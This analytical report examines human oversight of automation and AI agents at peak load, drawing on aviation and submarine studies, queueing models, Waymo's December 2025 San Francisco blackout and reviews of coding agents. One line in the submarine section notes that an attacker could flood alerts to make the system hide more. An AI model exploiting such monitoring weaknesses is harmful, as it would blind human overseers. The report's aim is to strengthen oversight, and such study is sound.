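In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) compared voluntary and forced handoffs of tasks between aviators and automation. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four ten-minute sessions in a cockpit simulation. In voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In forced sessions, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. The system calculated load from a model of the tasks and had advance information about upcoming tasks, so the experiment avoided the errors of measuring load with bodily sensors.

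The researchers paused the simulation to ask aviators questions such as which tasks had recently been automated. Scores for understanding were 0.85 and 0.82 with voluntary handoffs, and 0.70 and 0.57 with forced ones. But with forced handoffs, aviators were better at reporting the current state of the displays. Handoff type had no significant overall effect on workload.

Each pair of scores covers sessions without and with a panel showing the estimated workload and the system's thresholds. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and recommend hiding it by default, but their printed averages do not support this. Multitasking scores were higher with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64), and so were scores for predicting what would happen next. They reversed the sign of the multitasking scores in the analysis so that higher values would mean more workload,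 which may have caused a mix-up. Average workload ratings were between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions. This experiment is therefore not a good reason to hide the reasons for a handoff.

Voluntary handoffs also require the overseer to make another decision when busy. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), operators reported lower workload when the system could also change a robot's autonomy than when only they could. The study did not vary load separately, so it does not show which method is better when load is highest. As a compromise, the overseer can decide in a quiet period which tasks the system may take over later, and keep the power to take them back.

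### Estimating load from the vessel itself

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating an overseer's cognitive load on a submarine without putting sensors on the crew. The overseer operates combat systems and reviews security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates the alerts and explains its conclusions, but it produces more explanations than anyone can read.

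The proposed system would measure load from data the submarine already records. Load would count as high if more than 15 vessels were nearby, a weapon was powered, the submarine was travelling at periscope depth, or it had made three manoeuvres in an hour. As load rose, the AI would handle more low-value alerts itself and show the overseer only the riskiest step of an explanation. If communications allowed, it could pass difficult cases to a team on shore.

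A separate estimate would track exposure to attack through outside connections. During a routine communications session, load is low but exposure is high, so the system would show the overseer more alerts. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so the system would delay minor alerts.

This design is untested. Its central claim is that such data can predict when people review alerts less well, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. They also say that the thresholds need calibration. The load estimate describes the whole control room, so it would be the same for an expert and an exhausted novice. It could also be slow to fall, since three manoeuvres in ten minutes would keep it high for most of the next hour. The proposal is inconsistent about whether the number of alerts should count towards load. If it did, an attacker could flood the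 system with harmless alerts to make it hide more alerts.

### How adaptive support fails

**Support arrives after the queue has formed.** The overseer in the queueing example can handle 2.5 requests a minute without support and 4 with it. If a peak brings 3.5 a minute, then ignoring random variation, the backlog grows by one request for every minute that support is late and shrinks by only half a request a minute once support starts. A five-minute delay therefore takes ten minutes to clear. Heard and colleagues warn that a system that reconsiders its decisions only every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for that long. Counting incoming requests gives earlier warning than waiting for performance to drop.

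**Support switches back and forth.** At two requests a minute, the same overseer is busy 80% of the time without support and 50% with it. If support starts above 70% and stops below 70%, it will keep switching even though the load never changes. The threshold for stopping must be low enough that the overseer can manage afterwards:

stopping threshold < starting threshold × (handling time with support/handling time without it).

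Here that is 70% × 15/24, or about 44%. Performance triggers have the same problem, because good performance may result from the support the system is about to remove.

Requiring several estimates in a row before changing support gives less protection than it seems to, because successive estimates can share data. In Heard and colleagues' system, the first and third of three successive estimates shared 20 of their 30 seconds of data, so one short disturbance could affect all three. A minimum time between changes is a simpler protection. It matters most when workload peaks, because in the 2011 task-switching experiment described earlier, turning automation on and off harmed performance when demand was high.

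**The overseer may lose track of who is doing what.** An overseer of Rauffet's drones might leave an area empty, expecting the system to send a drone, when the system has just stopped doing so because estimated workload fell from level 5 to level 4. The overseer and the system may also both act on the same problem. The display should always show who is responsible for each task, and a sound should mark each change. The system should hand tasks back one at a time, and never in the middle of a request, because the overseer needs time to catch up on each one.

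Adaptive support gives automation more to do when over-reliance is most dangerous, and operators then check it less. Vogl and colleagues found that aviators looked less at an automated fuel task after voluntary handoffs, and interpreted this as greater trust. But the automation was designed to score only about 80%, so the aviators may also have missed errors by looking less.

Conklin and colleagues propose recording every alert the AI handles and requiring the overseer to review a sample. This would not make the peak much safer. Suppose the AI handles 180 alerts in a busy hour and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewing one in 20 would uncover an error about once every five and a half hours, while more than three errors an hour would go undetected. Reviews can keep the overseer in practice and reveal a rising error rate, but alerts that could do serious harm still need to go to a person at any load.

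### When to keep support constant

Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel performed better relative to their workload when a system could reallocate tasks and suggested when to switch between them than they did without this support, though the benefit varied by role and team. A designer choosing between adaptive and constant support needs a direct comparison of the two, and of the adaptive systems described above, only the one that Parasuraman and colleagues tested had a constant version.

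Constant support is better when it helps at every load and is quick to check, as the warnings in the robot experiment were. It is also better when load peaks arrive faster than the loop can respond, or when a late or mistaken change in support could cause an accident.

Adaptive support makes sense when the same support does real harm at some loads. Automating a whole task may leave an overseer bored and out of practice in quiet periods, so the overseer could do that task by hand until load rises. Other support should be removed when load peaks. For example, the forecast that led drone operators to rework their schedules might be useful in a quiet hour but hidden in a busy one. In both cases, load should change slowly and predictably enough for the system to adjust in time.

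A test should include a third condition, in which support changes as often as in the adaptive version but at times unrelated to the person's load. If that works equally well, the sensors and thresholds add nothing. The test should also cut off the load estimate during a peak in load. If support helps at every load, the safest response to a missing estimate is usually to leave the support on and tell the overseer that it will no longer change automatically.

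## Staffing for peaks in demand from vehicle fleets and AI agents

Adaptive support can reduce peaks in workload, but an organization still has to decide how many people to put on shift. The number of machines per person is an acceptable guide to staffing when machines need help independently of each other. Suppose one person oversees 100 driverless cars, and each car needs help once every 50 minutes on average. The overseer then receives an average of 20 requests every ten minutes. If the requests are independent, 30 or more would arrive in only about 2% of ten-minute periods, and 50 would almost never arrive.

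A power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can cause many machines to request help at once. If 30 of the 100 cars each reach a dark traffic light and make one extra request within the same ten minutes, the overseer gets 50 requests instead of 20. The load is two and a half times as high, although the staffing ratio hasn't changed.

Larger fleets are still vulnerable to events that affect many cars at once. Growing to 1,000 cars and ten overseers reduces random variation in ten-minute demand from about 22% of the average to 7%, which makes ordinary shifts more predictable. But an event that affects three in ten cars multiplies demand by two and a half, as it does in a smaller fleet. After years of smooth demand, a large operator may conclude that it can assign more cars to each overseer, which would leave it less able to cope with the next such event.

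### How a ten-minute spike becomes an hour of delay

In the single-overseer queue described earlier, the overseer can handle 4 requests a minute with support and 2.5 without it. Suppose requests arrive at 5 a minute for ten minutes and then fall back to 2. If we ignore random variation, the backlog grows each minute of the peak by the difference between demand and capacity, then shrinks each minute by the overseer's spare capacity.

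| | With support | Without support |
|---|---|---|
| Requests waiting when the spike ends | 10 | 25 |
| Further time needed to clear them | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Wait for a request made as the spike ends | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total waiting, added up over all machines | 75 minutes | 750 minutes |

Support raises capacity by 60% and cuts total waiting by 90%. The formula for the time needed to clear the backlog explains the difference:

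clearing time = length of spike × (spike rate − capacity)/(capacity − normal rate).

Losing support makes the top of the fraction larger and the bottom smaller, so the two effects multiply.

The backlog takes 50 minutes to clear on average, but if requests and handling times vary at random, as in the earlier model, the standard deviation is about 30 minutes, so a backlog lasting an hour and a half would not be unusual. In one respect the 50-minute estimate is too high, because a car waiting for help makes no new requests. With 25 of the 100 cars stopped, the backlog would clear in about 35 minutes. An operator who plans staffing from hourly averages would miss most of this delay, because the spike adds only 30 requests to the 120 that arrive in a normal hour.

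### Sharing one queue

Two overseers can each take requests from their own fleet or share one queue, with each request going to whoever is free first. Suppose each fleet makes two requests a minute and each request takes 24 seconds to handle, so both overseers are busy 80% of the time. With separate queues, the mean time from request to completion is 120 seconds. For two overseers sharing a queue, the standard formula is

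mean time = handling time/(1 − utilisation²) = 24/(1 − 0.64) = 67 seconds.

With separate queues, about a quarter of the time one overseer is idle while a request waits for the other. A shared queue prevents this without either overseer working faster.

| Mean time to resolve a request | Separate queues | Shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| One request a minute per fleet, with support | 20 s | 16 s |
| One request a minute per fleet, without support | 40 s | 29 s |
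| Two requests a minute per fleet, with support | 30 s | 20 s |
| Two requests a minute per fleet, without support | 120 s | 67 s |
| Interaction contrast | 70 s | 34 s |

Pooling therefore also halves the interaction between load and support. If an operator cannot make support more reliable, letting overseers share their requests can still reduce the harm from losing support at peak load.

Overseers have less context when requests are pooled. An overseer who has watched the same fleet all morning knows which street is closed and which car has a dirty camera, while a colleague who takes the next request from a shared queue has to find out. At this load, the gain from pooling would disappear if it added just 2.5 seconds to each request, because handling would then take 26.5 seconds, utilisation would rise to 88%, and the mean time would return to 120 seconds. With support, each request could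 take about 3.5 seconds longer before the gain disappeared. A compromise is to give each overseer a home fleet and pass requests to a colleague only when several are waiting.

Pooling helps with a spike only if the spike leaves some fleets unaffected. If the ten-minute spike hits one of the two fleets, two overseers sharing a queue end it with 20 requests waiting and need 20 minutes to clear them, compared with 25 requests and 50 minutes for an overseer working alone. However, the unaffected fleet shares the delay, so a request arriving from either fleet at the end of the spike would wait about four minutes. If the spike hits both fleets, 50 requests are waiting and take 50 minutes to clear, the same as with separate queues. Operators should therefore pool across cities or types of work that are unlikely to fail together.

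### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

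Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission describe the day, one from the company (Waymo, 2026) and one from the city's transportation agency. The agency's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on the records of the city's dispatchers, fire department and transit operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope with them for several hours |
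| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 PM to 8 PM | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

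Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. According to Waymo, the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably counts stops rather than vehicles, since only 829 cars were operating there.

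Waymo points out that the number of stops includes cars held up by traffic and by other drivers, not just those waiting for late answers, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The city's figures, by contrast, are an undercount. Its staff recorded 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but they were busy with the emergency and left many unrecorded. Neither set of figures gives the distribution of waiting times for confirmation requests, which is what a designer would most like to have.

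The order of events still fits the queueing example. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, as one would expect if a backlog outlasted its cause. The peak may also have come late because people delayed their reports, or because cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark intersections. Waymo didn't explain in its filing why requests surged five hours after the first signals failed. Whatever the reason, the number of dark signals at noon was a poor predictor of the load at five.

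During the power failure, calls also queued on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge that had delayed its cars. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

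There had been a warning six months earlier, when the hotline failed under what was in effect a small peak in demand. During another emergency one evening in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

Waymo has since made two changes to address the cause of the spike. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests, and one human decision can replace hundreds. However, the cars also cross more dark intersections without human confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partial evidence that this is safe, because Waymo does not say how many of them a person had confirmed.

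### Staffing figures and rules for remote assistance

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer questions that the cars send but do not watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. Some of the 70 belong to a separate team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 were available for routine questions.

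The ratio is already out of date. By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). If the number of agents had stayed the same, each would have had about 60 cars.

Even a current ratio would not show whether the staffing is adequate. If a request takes 24 seconds, 70 agents can handle at most 175 a minute, or one request from each of 3,000 cars every 17 minutes. That could be ample on an ordinary day. But if 400 cars in one city each asked for confirmation every two minutes, they would make 200 requests a minute, more than the entire worldwide staff could handle. To judge the staffing, an outsider would need the request rate and the handling time, both on an ordinary day and in an emergency.

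The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven developers of driverless vehicles for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and none would disclose how often remote staff intervene. The report found no federal standards for remote assistance. It closely examines transmission delays, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Such delays matter when they leave remote staff with an outdated view of the road, but a two-minute wait for a free agent would be 400 times as long as the longest of these averages. Wrong answers are also a danger. The report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

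In April 2026, California adopted rules for autonomous vehicles that set response times rather than staffing ratios. This is the better approach, because a company has to meet a response time whatever the load. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that since 1 July companies must staff an emergency line so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds. Remote assistants need training, certification and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car. The overview mentions no limit on the number of cars per assistant. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the rules require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official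 order, and allow the department to restrict the size of a fleet for public safety.

The 30-second rule applies to calls from emergency services. For requests from the cars, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7* requires a company to describe its response times and what triggers a request, as part of a written argument that its vehicles are safe. The new data reports can also miss slow responses to these requests, because they cover "vehicle immobilizations", meaning stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. They would leave out a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes and then drives itself away once an assistant answers. On Waymo's figures, this definition would exclude more than 96% of the long stops in December.

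EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that robotaxi companies in Texas will need licences and emergency response plans. San Francisco has asked for more, including plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a poor response to a blackout should lead regulators to demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. An exercise would be much better proof than a staffing ratio if it included a spike in demand and a loss of support at the same time.

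### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents that write code, move files or send messages also depend on people to approve their actions or review the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the checks did not catch, such as a mishandled special case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

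They found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who ordered a second review only when the first reviewer felt unsure would therefore have caught at most nine of the missed errors. Skill mattered more than confidence, as beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

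A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 tasks came from only six people and differed in difficulty, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, an agent's rare errors are harder to catch when it is usually right, as we would expect from research on complacency.

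Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so the 10.8-minute average overstates how long a careful check takes. Still, the figures suggest that overseers will check less when demand peaks. An overseer who receives eight finished tasks an hour has 7.5 minutes for each. At 5.8 minutes each, the tasks would fill 77% of the overseer's time, but at 10.8 minutes each, an hour's tasks would take 86 minutes. The overseer could then keep up only by checking less, and the overload would not show up as a queue.

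This last step is a projection. Dissanayake and colleagues varied how visible the errors were but kept workload constant and gave each person a single agent, so they did not test whether failed checks become more valuable as workload increases. They also could not measure an approval rate, because the agent changed the code directly without asking for permission.

An approval rate would be hard to interpret in any case. Suppose agents make 200 requests in a shift and four of them are harmful. An overseer who refuses exactly those four approves 98%, and so does one who refuses four harmless requests and approves all the harmful ones. An operator therefore has to plant some harmful requests to measure how many the overseer catches, just as wrong recommendations were planted in the peak-load test described earlier.

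Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying attention, and say that users also lose skills by delegating the work. This is a position paper based on existing research, with no new measurements. In one study it cites, which closely matches the experiment, experienced developers tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

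The paper recommends rotating overseers and adding friction so that people stop and think before they approve. The queueing model can estimate how much this friction adds to delays at peak load. If every review takes 21 seconds instead of 15, then at two requests a minute the mean time per request, including waiting, rises from 30 seconds to 70. If only the riskiest fifth of requests take the extra six seconds, it rises to about 36. Friction on every request could create the backlog that tempts people to approve without reading.

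### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

A driverless car waiting at an intersection does harm by waiting, so the deadline for helping cars in traffic is nearly always short. An AI agent's request to delete a folder can usually wait until morning, so an operator can let such requests pile up overnight. Some agent requests are more urgent, such as those from an agent halfway through moving a database or responding to a cyberattack. The deadline for answering an agent therefore has to depend on the action and its circumstances.

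The number of agents can also grow faster than the number of cars, because a company has to buy each car but a user can start 50 more agents in a minute. Cars that have stopped to wait for help don't make new requests, which holds down the fleet's request rate. Waiting does not limit requests from agents in the same way, since a user may start others while one waits for approval. Agents that run on the same model may also share its faults, and an update could make all of them ask the same unnecessary question on the same day.

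Pooling staff is harder when they oversee AI agents than when they oversee vehicles. A remote assistant in another city can see that a road is clear, but a reviewer who doesn't know the user may be unable to tell whether they wanted a file deleted. Often only the user knows, and they are usually busy with other work. A company can have pooled staff answer questions about general rules, such as whether an agent may send customer data outside the firm, and leave questions about the user's intentions to the user.

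### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to notice anomalies, guard against over-reliance, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. Article 14 sets no maximum number of systems per person and no response time. An overseer who could do all of this for one agent may be unable to do it for 30, so a developer who takes the duty seriously should show that overseers can still do it at peak load.

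The duty covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which excludes many coding agents. Driverless cars come under separate EU law on vehicle approval. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the amended text of the Act before relying on either pair of dates.

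### Preparing for a spike

The table uses the ten-minute spike to compare the options roughly. It assumes 100 cars and one overseer without support, and again ignores random variation.

| Measure | Waiting when the spike ends | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 minutes |
| Answer the shared question once for all cars, two minutes into the spike | 5 when the extra requests stop | 10 minutes |
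| Handle urgent requests first | 25, few of them urgent | 50 minutes |
| Let cars pull over while they wait | 25, doing less harm | 50 minutes |
| Run only 50 cars | No steady build-up | None |
| Bring in a second overseer after five minutes | 12 or 13 | 4 minutes |
| Bring in a second overseer as the spike ends | 25 | 8 minutes |

Removing requests at their source works best when they share a cause, as they did in San Francisco. It also makes each mistake more serious, because a wrong answer for a whole region affects every car in it rather than one intersection. For AI agents, the equivalent is a standing rule that permits actions a user can easily undo, so that the remaining requests are worth reading.

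Ranking requests by urgency does not reduce the total backlog, but it greatly speeds up the most important requests. If one in five requests in the spike is urgent and the overseer handles those first, the urgent requests take about 64 seconds on average, even as the others pile up. A car in front of an ambulance may send the same question as a car on an empty street, so identifying the urgent requests requires information from outside the cars, such as calls to the emergency hotline.

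Waiting for a person does less harm if the system can stop safely first. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars pull over if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. In December the problem was a shortage of available staff, and some of Waymo's cars stayed at the intersection until someone answered. The timer for pulling over should therefore start when the car requests help and run until it receives an answer, even if the connection is working. An AI agent can similarly save its work and release any files it has locked before it requests help.

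A cap on active machines has to reflect the worst event the operator plans to handle. At 70% utilisation on an ordinary day, an overseer could look after 87 of these cars without support and 140 with it. Those limits fall to 50 and 80 if the backlog must not grow during the spike. Running so few cars all the time is expensive, so an operator may prefer to cut the fleet when trouble starts. Delay then matters, because each extra minute of the spike adds 2.5 requests to the backlog and five minutes to the time needed to clear it. Cars already on the road also have to get home, while new agents can wait to start.

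Reserve staff are useful even when they arrive late. After the spike, one overseer without support can reduce the backlog by half a request a minute, while two can reduce it by three requests a minute. The reserve can spend quiet periods on work that is easy to drop, such as reviewing past decisions. Waymo has an incident team on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but it does not say in its filing whether any of them can answer the cars' requests.

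The event that causes a spike should not also disable the reserve or its tools. Suppose spikes occur in 1% of hours and support is down in 1%. If the two are independent, they coincide in one hour in 10,000, a risk an operator might reasonably accept, but if the same power cut causes both, they could coincide in one hour in 100. The San Francisco blackout reached Waymo's facilities about two hours before the surge in requests. The company does not report any effect on remote assistance, but a control room on the same grid as its fleet could lose its support just when requests from the cars surge.
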